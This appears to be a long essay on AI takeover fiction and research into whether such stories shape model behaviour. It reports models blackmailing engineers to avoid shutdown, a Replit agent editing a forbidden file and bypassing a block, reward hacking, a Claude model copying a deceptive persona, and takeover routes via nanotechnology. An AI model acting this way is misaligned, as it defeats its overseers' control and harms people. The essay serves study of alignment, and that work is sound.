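Some readers in 2022 took the role-identification half literally, or pretended to. In a comment under *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, Iceman, who wrote *Friendship Is Optimal*, jokingly told future models that they were more likely to be CelestAI, the novella's pony-loving AI, than Clippy, because the internet has more text about *My Little Pony* than about paperclips. The comment linked to the novella and the television show, and recommended transcripts for any model that couldn't process video yet. A joking reply quoted an invented interview, dated a year in the future, as evidence that humans are better off as ponies, and someone else disputed the interview's authority. If text could steer a superintelligence, people with different hopes for it would presumably compete in much this way.

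One reader, Yitz, proposed filling the web with plausible stories about friendly takeoffs so that an AI would recognise itself in one of them. Another reader replied that recognition was not enough, because Clippy's takeover attracts HQU only in that it would bring a high reward, and friendly stories offer little help to a system seeking more reward. Yitz suggested writing a friendly story with an even larger reward, describing this as "a Pascal's Mugging on the bot".

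A third reader, Algon, doubted this would work, because training methods usually discount later rewards. If an AI gets one point per turn and each turn counts for 1 per cent less than the one before, the total is worth only 100 points, even if it collects them forever. A 0.001 per cent chance of 100 points is worth a thousandth of a point, so the AI shouldn't give up a single turn for it.

The same limit would stop HQU if it could only collect its usual reward for longer. In the story, Clippy instead raises the reward itself, but another commenter noted that common number formats can represent infinity. If an infinite reward is possible, every plan with any chance of reaching it has the same infinite expected value, so the AI has no reason to prefer taking over the world to sitting still.

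### From joke to hypothesis

Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (March 2025) that training a powerful model to predict blog posts about how powerful models will have bad goals makes it more likely to adopt bad goals. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

Turner later said the problem was still "pretty hypothetical", according to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, though he thinks the mechanism is probably real. He is struck by how closely the misbehaviour of actual models matches what people had predicted online. The predictions may simply have been right, researchers may find only what they look for, or the predictions may have helped cause the behaviour.

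In *the void* (2025), nostalgebraist, the commenter who had questioned HQU's design in 2022, gave a fuller account of how this could happen. Developers taught text predictors to play a helpful AI assistant before any such assistant existed, so the training text could not show how one behaves. On this account, models filled in the character partly from whatever people had written about AI, including warnings that it would turn on its makers. In *The persona selection model*, Anthropic researchers similarly treat a chatbot as a language model simulating a character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine what the chatbot does. If they are right, developers rely on role identification whenever they tell a model it is an assistant.

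Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, agreed with most of nostalgebraist's essay but thought such warnings had little effect. He imagined a model with only a good and a bad persona. More discussion of misalignment might shift the balance between them by a couple of bits, multiplying the odds of the bad one by about four. For comparison, HQU's climb from 0.001 to 0.1 per cent takes 6.6 bits. Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, applies far more pressure than a couple of bits. Another researcher, Vivek Hebbar, replied that training may not work like Bayesian updating at all, and that Hubinger's point might at best halve the worry.

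### Fine-tuning on documents about AI

Several experiments show that a model can apply a description of an AI to itself. In one that Transformer describes, researchers fine-tuned a model (trained it further on a small dataset) on statements such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When they told the model in a prompt that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German. It had combined two facts about a fictional chatbot and applied them to itself, which is a harmless version of HQU's inference.

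In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested a more harmful trait. They wrote two sets of fake articles and blog posts, one saying that Claude constantly reward hacks and the other that it never does. The model they trained on the first set was more likely to cheat when a task made cheating tempting. *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, by the AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, points out that the difference nearly vanished after every kind of post-training that addressed behaviour. It also argues that fine-tuning on documents makes them far more prominent to a model than they would be within a huge body of pretraining text.

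The closest real case to HQU's confusion happened at Anthropic by accident. The company had published transcripts from an experiment in which an earlier Claude model deceived its trainers. According to the system card for Claude 4, which Transformer quotes, a later model sometimes adopted "the persona of the deceptive AI" during training, probably because it had read those transcripts. Anthropic needed additional measures to remove the behaviour. The AI in the transcripts shared the new model's name, which made it a much closer match than HQU had.

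### Pretraining with more or less AI discourse

To test whether ordinary reading affects a model, researchers have to change its training data from the beginning. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues did this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, training each on about 550 billion tokens and changing only the material about AI. For one model, they used a list of terms to remove most discussion of AI, along with text about sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000. The list flagged 9.3 per cent of the main training data. For two others, they kept the ordinary text and added about 1 per cent of synthetic documents, in which AIs behave badly for one model and well for the other. The documents imitate research papers, news articles, science fiction, film summaries and other forms.

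The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in 4,174 situations. They had generated the synthetic documents from 2,671 of these situations and held back the other 1,503 to test whether the effect extended to situations not used for the documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

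| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, which carried over to the held-out questions. The bad examples added six points where the documents matched the questions and nothing elsewhere. Each question has only two answers, so a model that guessed would score 50 per cent. The 45 and 51 per cent figures may reflect a model with no consistent tendency as much as one that has learned to behave badly.

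After identical post-training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained with bad examples also did better than the ordinary one, though it should have done worse if the effect were a simple self-fulfilling prophecy. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

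They also tried fiction, effectively testing Yitz's proposal. One collection had 5,219 public-domain stories with a kind AI written in, including a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. Another had 28,872 stories about a virtuous entity referred to by a special label instead of "AI". Both did much worse than the targeted documents. The researchers suspect that too much of the text is plot and scenery, and that a 6.9-billion-parameter model can't generalize from stories about a kind companion to a decision about resisting shutdown.

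Tice and colleagues could do only one training run of each kind, so they can't say how much of any difference might be due to chance. Their models were also too small to carry out long tasks. A multiple-choice answer shows what a model predicts an assistant would do, which may differ from what the model itself would do.

### Stories about admirable AIs

Anthropic had better results with fiction on larger models. In 2025 its researchers had put models from several companies into fictional dilemmas, and some of the models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, concluded that Claude 4's safety training, which was almost entirely chat, hadn't prepared it to act on its own with software tools. They think that in an unfamiliar situation the model took the prompt for the beginning of a dramatic story and acted like the AIs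 in such stories. They also found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which suggests that its safety training was partly tied to the character of Claude.

Kutasov and colleagues therefore generated stories in which an AI acts according to Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Many were about ordinary difficult conversations, and none involved blackmail. The stories described the AI's reasons and inner state, and showed it setting healthy boundaries, managing self-criticism and staying calm. Training on about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) together with documents about the constitution cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with training on the documents alone. The best version of this combined training reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

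Tice's disappointing stories often put the good AI in a supporting role, while Anthropic's described the AI's thoughts and explained its choices. That may account for the different results, but the models and tests also differed. Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure what made the stories work, and say that any stories about kind, ethical AIs might have the same effect. Fiction also wasn't their most efficient tool. On a different set of tests, training on 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advised people on ethical dilemmas reduced misbehaviour from 22 per cent to about 1 per cent.

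Ars Technica (2026) covered this work under the headline *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"*. Anthropic said the blackmail came mainly from internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. But its researchers added good stories without removing the bad ones. Their result shows that fiction can improve a model's behaviour, but Anthropic's explanation for the blackmail remains only a plausible inference.

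### How long it lasts and how far it reaches

The evidence on whether later training erases these effects is mixed. Fake articles about reward hacking lost most of their influence after later training, but the good examples in Tice's study kept theirs. In an earlier summary of *Alignment Pretraining*, the researchers also reported that harmless further training could partly undo post-training and move models back towards their earlier rates of misalignment. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of the constitution documents survived reinforcement learning, but they don't describe testing the stories separately.

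Even a lasting effect may not carry over to other situations. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model directly on dilemmas like those in their tests, its scores on those tests improved but its results on separate audits did not. In Tice's study, the good examples barely changed the models' broad personality traits, such as openness and agreeableness. A good score on blackmail tests may therefore be a poor guide to how a model behaves elsewhere. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic increasingly needs to study the inner workings of its models to anticipate how training will shape their alignment.

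These experiments all concern whether a model takes on the role of a rogue AI. In none of them did a model calculate that a takeover would bring it an astronomical reward, so they don't test that motive. AI Futures Project expects rewards to shape future systems more than reading does, since developers are using a growing share of their computing power to train models to succeed at hard tasks. It cites a coding agent at the software company Replit that had instructions not to edit a critical file. Without needing a villain to imitate, the agent edited the file anyway, wrote a separate script when the company blocked its access, and finally tried to talk users into making the change. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training that rewards cheating.

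No one has isolated the effect of "That Alien Message" or the Clippy story either. A commenter on *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* suggested fine-tuning a small model on Yudkowsky's writing or on short stories about misaligned AI. The reply was that similar evidence already existed and that scattering such text through pretraining would be a more interesting test. Tice and colleagues later did that with about 5 billion tokens of synthetic documents. A 10,000-word story is roughly 13,000 tokens, so they added the equivalent of nearly 400,000 stories to get a six-point increase.

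However, how closely a story fits a model's situation may matter more than how many such stories the model reads. A single text changes how HQU behaves because it fits HQU's situation. AI Futures Project concedes in a footnote that if its own scenario proved eerily accurate, an AI might identify itself as the AI in the story.

### Should developers filter out such stories?

Some evidence supports filtering. Removing most AI discussion cut misaligned answers by about a third on one set of Tice's questions and by nearly half on the other, while average scores on ability tests fell by only one percentage point. Filtering could also keep practical knowledge from a hostile model. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that without access to discussions of security measures, such a model would have to work out for itself how to evade them, and would make more mistakes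 that people could catch.

But good examples worked far better than filtering, and they don't require anyone to find and delete every portrayal of a sinister AI online. In the discussion of *Alignment Pretraining*, the researchers said they didn't expect to recommend filtering out AI discourse. A commenter called Jozdien had warned that if flawed training later rewarded a model for cheating, a model with no concept of reward hacking might go further wrong, because it would lack the context to recognise and correct the problem. Filtering also can't remove a motive that a capable system could work out for itself, as one science fiction writer pointed out in reply to Transformer, citing instrumental convergence.

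The pseudonymous researcher janus, replying to nostalgebraist, objected that any alignment method that fails once a model encounters certain ideas is brittle and will eventually fail. janus was more worried about clumsy attempts to suppress a role. Models that have read about Sydney, the erratic persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, may sometimes slip into that role. If developers respond by penalising every mention of Sydney, the models may learn to hide what they know, and that habit could spread. janus would rather teach a model to acknowledge Sydney's influence and explain how it differs from Sydney.

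Developers could also keep the stories and label them. In conditional pretraining, they mark some texts as examples of bad AI behaviour and train the model not to act on the marked material. Transformer reports that a filter has to catch roughly 90 per cent of the harmful examples to work, whereas a model can learn what the labelled examples have in common and recognise unlabelled ones. The accident with Claude 4 also suggests targeting transcripts of a model's predecessors misbehaving, which is narrower than targeting fiction in general.

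All of these are choices for AI companies, and few people in the debate ask writers to stop writing such stories. AI Futures Project thinks one more story would make almost no difference, and that if a superintelligence's conduct ever depends on such details of its reading, its developers have already failed. nostalgebraist, in a comment on *the void*, also saw no need for self-censorship, but complained that people describe AI catastrophes in loving detail and hardly ever describe the AI they would like to have. He wanted accounts of that AI to be as specific and compelling as those of the disasters.

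## How do the stories get from software to the physical world?

An AI that controls only computers can act on the physical world through connected devices and through people it pays or deceives, but those people work at human speed and may stop. Yudkowsky and Gwern both get past this limit by ending their stories with self-replicating molecular machines. The machines are quite different, and the stories leave different parts of the problem unsolved.

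### The 2006 draft

Yudkowsky had worked out the ending of *That Alien Message* before he wrote the story. *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a chapter for a book on global catastrophes, presents much the same route as non-fiction. MIRI's Korean version of the draft, *전세계적 위험에 인공지능이 미칠 수 있는 긍정적•부정적 영향*, is dated 31 August 2006, almost 21 months before the story appeared.

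The AI in the chapter learns to predict how proteins fold, well enough to design new ones for particular jobs. It gets people to make the molecules, which form a crude molecular machine. That machine builds a better one, and so on up to mature nanotechnology. The captives in the story do the same with alien chemistry. Yudkowsky guesses that the process would take the AI about a week, while the captives take three alien days.

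Yudkowsky also explains in the chapter that a fast mind would want such machines because it needs "rapid infrastructure", a way of acting on the world at its own pace. Molecular machines would provide this because their basic operations are fast and atoms are precise, ready-made parts. The narrator of *That Alien Message* says that only after the third generation of machines could humanity "finally begin to do things at a reasonable speed".

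Yudkowsky is more tentative in the chapter than in the story. He stresses that the scenario is just one he came up with, and that an AI with millennia of subjective time might think of something better. The captives in the story have never built a nanomachine, because any they attempt at home melts, as do their AIs. Yet they read a handful of alien physics papers, do their engineering in simulation, and apparently succeed on the first attempt. The ending therefore assumes that a good enough mind can replace most experiments with calculation.

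### Gwern's ecosystem

"Grey goo" usually means runaway nanomachines that consume everything around them. Gwern uses the term in *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, but his narrator says that a single virus-sized machine able to take apart any molecule is infeasible because of thermodynamics and chemistry. The Clippy2s instead design an ecosystem of machines. Each runs a neural network of about 10,000 parameters, and together they spread, feed, copy themselves and coordinate without supervision. Gwern loosely models them on networks of living cells, especially xenobots, small clusters of frog cells that researchers have shaped to move and work together.

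At one byte per parameter, such a network is 10 kilobytes. A coronavirus, one of Gwern's comparisons, has a genome of about 30,000 letters, or 7.5 kilobytes, so a program of this size can fit into something microscopic and have large effects. But a virus uses its host's machinery to copy itself, while Gwern's machines would have to carry their own and also run the network.

Yudkowsky outlines how the captives get their machines made but says almost nothing about what the machines are like. Gwern describes the machines in his story without saying who makes the first ones.

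### From tiny factories to "diamondoid bacteria"

The engineer Eric Drexler championed molecular nanotechnology, the idea of building things molecule by molecule with machinery on the same scale. Chemists ordinarily mix molecules in a liquid or gas and rely on random collisions. In mechanosynthesis, a tiny arm would instead hold a reactive molecule and press it exactly where the designer wanted it. A factory full of such arms could build a second factory. Starting from one machine weighing a trillionth of a gram, roughly as much as a bacterium, 60 doublings would produce about a tonne of machines, which would take two and a half days at one doubling an hour.

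This calculation assumes that the machines never run short of materials or energy. Some bacteria can double every 20 minutes in ideal conditions, but shortages stop them from covering the planet. So anyone who fears nanomachines has to explain what the machines could do that bacteria can't.

Yudkowsky argues that engineered structures could be stronger than biological ones. Weak forces hold folded proteins and cell membranes together, but an engineer could in principle use strong bonds throughout, as in diamond, and reach designs that evolution cannot reach by small steps. In his post *AGI Ruin*, he imagined "diamondoid bacteria" that would live on sunlight and air, spread around the world and kill everyone at once. titotal objected that the backbone of a protein also consists of strong bonds, and that enzymes, the proteins that drive chemical reactions in cells, work because they are flexible.

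A longer investigation, *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023), traced the phrase to a September 2021 tweet by Yudkowsky and found no scientific paper that used it. Diamondoid mechanosynthesis, however, was a real research programme. Chemists use "diamondoid" for a family of cage-shaped hydrocarbons that are unusually strong and stable. In the early 2000s the theorists Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration, which hoped to build with such materials. Its members planned to place atoms on a diamond surface, assemble complex structures, do this on many sites in parallel, and then build a factory that could copy itself. They expected to finish the first three steps by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

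### What the laboratories achieved

As far as titotal could tell, the collaboration's publications were all theoretical. One examined a tool for putting a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. A tool can't grip single atoms by friction, so it has to bond to the pair and then break that bond. In the simulation, lowering the pair onto the surface was easy and released about 3 electronvolts (a unit on the scale of single chemical bonds). Pulling the tool away and leaving the pair behind took about 5 electronvolts, but tearing the pair off again took only about 3, so the pair usually came back up with the tool. A version with germanium at the tip failed four times out of five, and one with silicon failed every time.

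In a later and more detailed simulation, the germanium tool succeeded every time, which titotal found surprising but didn't feel able to judge. Collisions between tools were another problem, because a factory would need huge numbers of them close together. Two that met tip to tip would fuse, and a tool that touched the side of another would pick up hydrogen and stop working.

Only one experimental team joined the project. Its leader, Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham, had criticised these proposals in detail in 2004 but still thought them worth trying. He told titotal that his team spent ten months on diamond and got only a few blurred images of the surface. The microscope brings a very fine tip close to the sample. On silicon, researchers can repair a damaged tip by pressing it into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so they have to move the tip to a piece of metal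 to repair it, then move it back. Moriarty's team turned to silicon and built a switch that a tip could flip mechanically. The collaboration seems to have faded in the early 2010s.

The table sets what a diamond nanofactory would need against the closest results that titotal found by 2023.

| Requirement | Closest result |
|---|---|
| See individual atoms on diamond with a force microscope | One group had done it |
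| Place carbon atoms on a diamond surface | Simulations only |
| Move single atoms across a surface | IBM did it with xenon in 1990, and another team did it with silicon in 2003 using mechanical force alone |
| Pick up a molecule and set it down elsewhere | A molecular arm did this, driven by chemical changes such as acidity |
| Build a simple three-dimensional object with a microscope tip | Nobody had done it |
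| Build a factory that copies itself | Nobody had done it |

Living cells already do something like the last of these. titotal thought that work with DNA was the most promising part of the field. Researchers had folded DNA into cubes, spheres and flasks, and one team had used a DNA device against tumours in mice. titotal guessed that diamond nanofactories, if they are possible at all, would take at least 60 years at the current rate of research. Enthusiasts had a poor record of predicting progress. In 1999, for example, Yudkowsky predicted that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010.

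The sixty-year estimate is for human researchers, and the stories are about much faster minds, but titotal argued that experiments would still slow them down. Nobody can solve the equations of quantum chemistry exactly for large systems, so researchers use approximations and have to check the results in a laboratory. People have to order parts, prepare samples and work out why the last attempt failed. An AI that relied on people would have to work at their pace, and to do without them it would first need an automated laboratory, which people would have to build.

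titotal was writing when AI mainly helped with coding and funding applications. AI can now do far more of the theoretical work, which weakens part of the argument, but more theory wouldn't have given Moriarty's team a sharper picture of its diamond.

### A million superintelligences

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked on *AI 2027*, replied that the relevant question was whether a million superintelligences could build a nanofactory within a few years, not how fast human research was moving. If they needed ten years or more, he thought, they would probably have better ways to take over.

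Kokotajlo began by imagining a galactic empire of superintelligences with a million years to work. He and titotal agreed that the empire would manage to build a machine if that machine was possible at all. Both gave a probability of about 95 per cent that some self-replicating machine more impressive than natural life is possible if designers can use any material. For diamondoid machines, Kokotajlo gave 80 per cent and titotal gave 10 per cent or less.

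The remaining question was how far one could scale down from the galaxy. Kokotajlo reasoned that nobody knows, to within many powers of ten, how much computing and experiment the problem needs. A million superintelligences could supply many powers of ten more than humanity has supplied, so he thought they had a fair chance of supplying enough. He put the chance of some very powerful nanofactory at 50 per cent, and of a diamondoid one only 5 per cent. He admitted these numbers were guesses, and thought titotal's were too.

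Another reader pointed out that giving up diamond means giving up the stiff parts that would let a machine put each atom exactly where it belongs. Softer parts jiggle, so each step works only some of the time, and the machine needs systems for repair and recycling, as a cell does. The self-replicator that both men thought possible might therefore be closer to an improved microbe than to Drexler's factory.

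Kokotajlo also gave his superintelligences "an obedient human nation of servants". titotal doubted that so many AIs would cooperate, or that nobody in the nation would warn outsiders. A bigger problem for the stories is that an AI that commands a nation already has much of the power the nanomachines are supposed to bring. Under Kokotajlo's assumptions, nanotechnology might complete a takeover, but it wouldn't explain how a program running on stolen computers began one.

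### What a lower bound has to show

In November 2023, in the comments under titotal's investigation, Yudkowsky broadly endorsed a reply that was almost certainly Kokotajlo's first. He wrote that he had mostly switched to the phrase "covalently bonded" bacteria because "diamondoid" made people worry that nobody knows how to assemble diamond.

Yudkowsky offered the example in *AGI Ruin* as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, not as a forecast. If a human can think of one plan that would kill everyone, a much smarter mind could do at least as well, and would probably do something else. Finding a flaw in the human's plan therefore doesn't show that the smarter mind is safe.

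But a plan sets a lower bound only if it would work, and nobody has shown that this one would. One LessWrong reader compared the argument to a warning that a ship will sink because its boilers are about to explode. An engineer shows that the boilers are sound, and whoever gave the warning says the ship will hit a sandbar instead. The reader's point was that this may be true, but passengers should be a little less worried than before. Someone else replied that the warning was about a saboteur, and that the boilers were only one example of what a saboteur might do.

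How much less worried they should be depends on how independent the dangers are. Suppose a saboteur has five independent methods, each with a 30 per cent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent. Ruling out the boilers lowers it only to 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 per cent. But if all five methods depend on the same doubtful assumption, evidence against one counts against all of them. Yudkowsky's examples may all depend on the assumption that a superintelligence could design complicated physical devices with very few experiments.

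### Factories, labour and power

Readers of the Clippy story, *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, had raised a more ordinary version of this problem in 2022. One asked what Clippy does once it has the internet. New kinds of goods need factories, which people have to build. An AI that stayed hidden could spend its stolen money on specialised equipment and have a foothold in the physical world a month later. Clippy attacks openly, so people may panic and shut everything down before it gets that foothold. By hurrying, it risks losing suppliers and workers as well as being exposed.

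Another commenter, PoignardAzur, added that power stations would soon stop once nanomachines began killing people. Clippy would have to replace the workers in mines, pipelines, trucks and nuclear plants with whatever robots it could build in a few days, and the robots would need electricity too. Gwern answered that readers kept forgetting the nuclear war and engineered plagues in his story. He also argued that some computers need much less electricity than all of civilisation, and that Clippy would have plenty of time to solve the problem.

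Gwern is right about the quantity of electricity. If each of Clippy's billion devices draws 200 watts, they use 200 gigawatts, or about 6 per cent of the world's average electricity supply. But the devices are scattered among homes and offices around the world, so most of the grid would have to keep working to power them. A nuclear war would make that harder. Clippy2 could retreat to a few sites with their own power. In the story it does move to safer hardware and manufacture more, but Gwern doesn't say in which factories.

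PoignardAzur accepted that Clippy could kill everyone, given what the story had already assumed, but doubted that it would survive for long afterwards, because it would have to spend years rebuilding mining, refining and industry from rubble, and for the first few months a single break in its supply chain could destroy it. Another reader thought people who work with software underestimate how hard physical work is, but expected this difficulty to delay a takeover by only months or years. Even that delay would be long compared with the takeover in the story, which takes only a month.

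Working nanomachines would remove most of these difficulties, since they would replace both factories and workers. But Clippy has to get the first ones made while the people who run the factories are still alive and cooperating, and Gwern leaves out this step.

### Whoever controls the machines

Aegeus, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, complained about this gap in a discussion of another story, *AI takeoff story*, which is also on Gwern's reading list. In the pattern Aegeus describes, a story starts with plausible developments in AI and ends with a superintelligence that has nanotechnology and converts the universe into paperclips, but leaves out the middle, which readers most want explained.

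Aegeus also argued that such endings are hardly about AI. If somebody has nanomachines that can take over the world before anyone can react, it makes little difference whether an AI or a human controls them. The danger then comes from technological progress in general, and the obvious precaution is to make sure nobody invents the machines.

This is a fair criticism of the endings, but AI still matters in two ways. An AI might be the only thing able to invent the machines soon, and it would not need air, food or people after using them, whereas a human attacker usually wants the world to stay habitable. In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky treated nanotechnology as a separate danger and preferred that safe AI come first, because it could help people deal with nanotechnology. Nanotechnology would probably provide huge computers, which might make AI easier to build but no easier to make safe.

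### Where the premises stand in 2026

The first step in Yudkowsky's route is now possible. AlphaFold2, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2020, predicts the shapes of most proteins well, and two of its creators, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Harvard Medicine (2024) notes that AI models still haven't resolved all of biologists' questions. For example, AlphaFold2 predicts a protein's final shape but not how the chain of amino acids folds into it. Researchers are also getting better at designing new proteins, and David Baker received the other half of the prize for that work.

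General molecular assemblers still don't exist. Yudkowsky's one-week timeline starts when a fast, superhuman intelligence can solve protein folding. AlphaFold2 is not such an intelligence, so the lack of assemblers since 2020 doesn't refute him, but it does show that predicting protein shapes was not the only major obstacle. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomised trial of physical laboratory work with 153 novices, in which help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to completing a core set of biology tasks.

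Yudkowsky has said that AI's success with proteins was predictable. According to *A Critique of Yudkowsky's Protein Folding Heuristic*, he reasoned that evolution repeatedly found proteins that fold reliably, so the problem must have a structure that machine learning could pick up from enough data. This reasoning does not extend to diamondoid machines, because evolution has never produced one. AlphaFold2 also learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that scientists had worked out by experiment over several decades. No comparable collection exists for molecular machines made of diamond, so an AI learning to design them in the same way would first need somebody to do the experiments.

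## What do other takeover stories do differently?

The AIs in "That Alien Message" and the Clippy story take power from people who would have stopped them if they had known in time. Other alignment writers have imagined an AI that gives people something close to what they asked for, or a system that does harm without wanting anything.

### A happy world by force

Yudkowsky's "Failed Utopia #4-2" (January 2009) begins after an AI has finished taking over, and follows one of the people under its control. Stephen Grass wakes in a stone cell. His body is younger, a fingertip he lost years ago has grown back, and his wedding ring is gone. He is with the most beautiful woman he has ever met, who came into existence five minutes earlier. A withered figure appears and explains their situation with a fable. A fool who was very nearly wise found a lamp with an infant genie in it, raised the genie on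 stories about what makes people happy, and wished for everyone to be happy. He added 107 precautions, including bans on lying and on tampering with anyone's mind, and the genie then grew up over about three hours.

The woman tells Grass that the genie is a self-improving AI. It has concluded that men and women cannot make each other as happy as specially designed partners could. Because it isn't allowed to change people's minds to suit each other, it has moved all the men to Mars and all the women somewhere far away, and has made a companion for each of them. It has also stopped ageing, prevented lethal violence and adjusted human bodies to thrive on cake. It expects humanity to be much happier within about a week.

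The genies of folklore often grant the literal words of a wish and miss its intent. Yudkowsky's AI tells Grass that it can predict every argument he will make, and that it knows how people would have wanted it programmed, but "was not programmed to care". Some commenters on the story still tried to word a safer wish. One proposed asking for a future in which he would not regret the wish, and another answered that the genie would remove his capacity for regret. Commenters then argued at length about whether a machine that could understand a sentence would also understand the obvious intention behind it. It probably would, but that wouldn't help Grass, because his AI already understands. A 108th precaution might have saved his marriage, but the AI would then have looked for another omission.

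One of the 107 precautions does work. It requires the AI to cease to exist once 90 per cent of humanity has asked it to die. When Grass makes his request, the count is at about 89.8 per cent, and the AI disappears moments later. But its changes remain, and the men will need decades to rebuild enough technology to reach the women. The rule counts only humans, so the companions have no vote, although Yudkowsky confirmed in the comments that they are sentient.

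Many readers liked the result. One called it an "epic improvement" on the present, and another struggled to find a reason not to prefer it. A third asked what was so terrible about a few decades apart. Others pointed out that people also have parents, siblings and friends of the opposite sex, and that the scheme has no obvious place for gay or bisexual people. In a later discussion, a critic complained that the story treats women only as objects of romance. A defender replied that the plot lasts perhaps ten minutes, which the hero spends in shock and grief, and that the AI's idea of happiness is meant to be wrong.

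The readers who approved were mostly comparing Grass's world with their own, in which everyone ages and dies. Yudkowsky, in his title, compares it with what a correctly designed AI could have provided. An AI that stopped ageing and left families together would have been even better, so a reader can prefer Mars to the present and still agree that the utopia failed.

The story also makes approval a poor test of whether the AI did the right thing, because the AI chose this world for its effect on people's feelings. One reader found this the most horrifying part and predicted that men and women would no longer want to reunite by the time they could. Another thought the story would be more disturbing if the count never reached 90 per cent and began to fall as people settled in. In that version, Grass would be one of a shrinking number of rebels, and the readers who liked Mars would resemble the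 people who had stopped objecting.

### Takeover by consent

The AI in Iceman's *Friendship Is Optimal* (2012) needs people's consent, whereas Grass is most upset that nobody asked him. According to TV Tropes, a wiki about storytelling, the toy company Hasbro commissions an official *My Little Pony* online game from Hofvarpnir Studios. The studio's head, an AI expert called Hanna, builds CelestAI, an AI version of the show's Princess Celestia. She gives it the goal of satisfying everybody's values "through friendship and ponies", and it may do so only with their consent.

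Iceman tells the story in the third person and mostly follows the people who deal with CelestAI. Players can emigrate to the game permanently and live there as ponies by having their minds uploaded, which destroys the original brain. CelestAI learns what each person wants, makes a suitable offer and waits, never forcing anyone to accept. Meanwhile, the ordinary world empties and becomes a worse place to stay. TV Tropes notes that CelestAI gains enough influence outside the game to arrange events so that almost anyone would agree, even if reluctant at first.

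A requirement of consent restricts what an AI may do to someone who refuses, but not what it may do to change the answer. Even without manipulation, asking again and again is powerful when a refusal is temporary and an acceptance is permanent. If a person has a 1 per cent chance of saying yes on any given day, and each day is independent of the others, the chance of at least one yes in a year is

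1 − 0.99³⁶⁵ ≈ 97 per cent.

CelestAI, the superintelligence in Iceman's novella, has far better ways to influence people than repetition. Bukal, who commented on a draft, liked how often Iceman shows people leaving a conversation with a superintelligence in the state of mind it wanted. He suggested making this clearer by having CelestAI tell different people contradictory things.

The problem with Hanna's wording becomes clearer as CelestAI grows. It converts the Earth, and later other worlds, into computers that run its ponies' lives. It counts only the values of beings that fit its definition of a human, so it also takes apart alien civilisations that don't fit. The uploaded people know little of this and are happy.

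Some readers found the future in *Friendship Is Optimal* appealing. TV Tropes lists the novella under "Misaimed Fandom" because people had to be told that it was cosmic horror and not wish-fulfilment. A commenter on *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* said "I could live with CelestAI" and doubted that the most likely outcome would be as good. *my favorite depiction of utopia*, a forum post for people who hope to create a good future with AI, includes both *Friendship Is Optimal* and "Failed Utopia #4-2" in a list of utopian or "utopia-adjacent" worlds. The post recommends thinking about where a utopia might fall short, so being on the list isn't necessarily praise.

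These reactions weaken the stories as deterrents. Someone who expects an AI to kill everyone may reasonably see CelestAI as a lucky escape, and a developer who feels that way might accept a goal that is only nearly right. The stories still show that a powerful AI could make a small mistake permanent, though they were never very good evidence that a nearly right goal leads to misery. A reader who would enjoy being a pony can accept the point about permanence more easily than most, because CelestAI will never let anyone change the requirement to be a pony.

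### Ordinary progress, with a gap in the middle

After GPT-3, writers could base takeover stories on a real technology, and some did so without a brilliant inventor or a fateful wish. Edouard Harris's *AI takeoff story* (2021) reads like a history of the field in a universe where the scaling hypothesis is right. There, each neural network design has a maximum capability, which is higher for bigger networks and simpler designs. How close a network gets to that maximum depends on the size and variety of its training data and on the computing power used to train it. Harris writes that a quadrillion games of noughts and crosses won't make a network smart, but a quadrillion words of text might.

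Researchers in the story resist this conclusion because it makes their clever designs look like a waste of time. The groups that accept it early get ahead by combining simple models with huge datasets and hard problems. Harris was right about the general direction, but less right that developers would hardly need to clean their data, since real companies put a lot of work into filtering and selecting it.

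No single character drives these events, and there is not much of a mind to portray. As Aegeus reads the story, so many companies build AIs for the stock market, large technology firms or cyberwarfare that one of them eventually stumbles on a system that improves itself and then works out nanotechnology. The takeover is therefore a by-product of competition, and if any one company had been stopped, another would have made the discovery.

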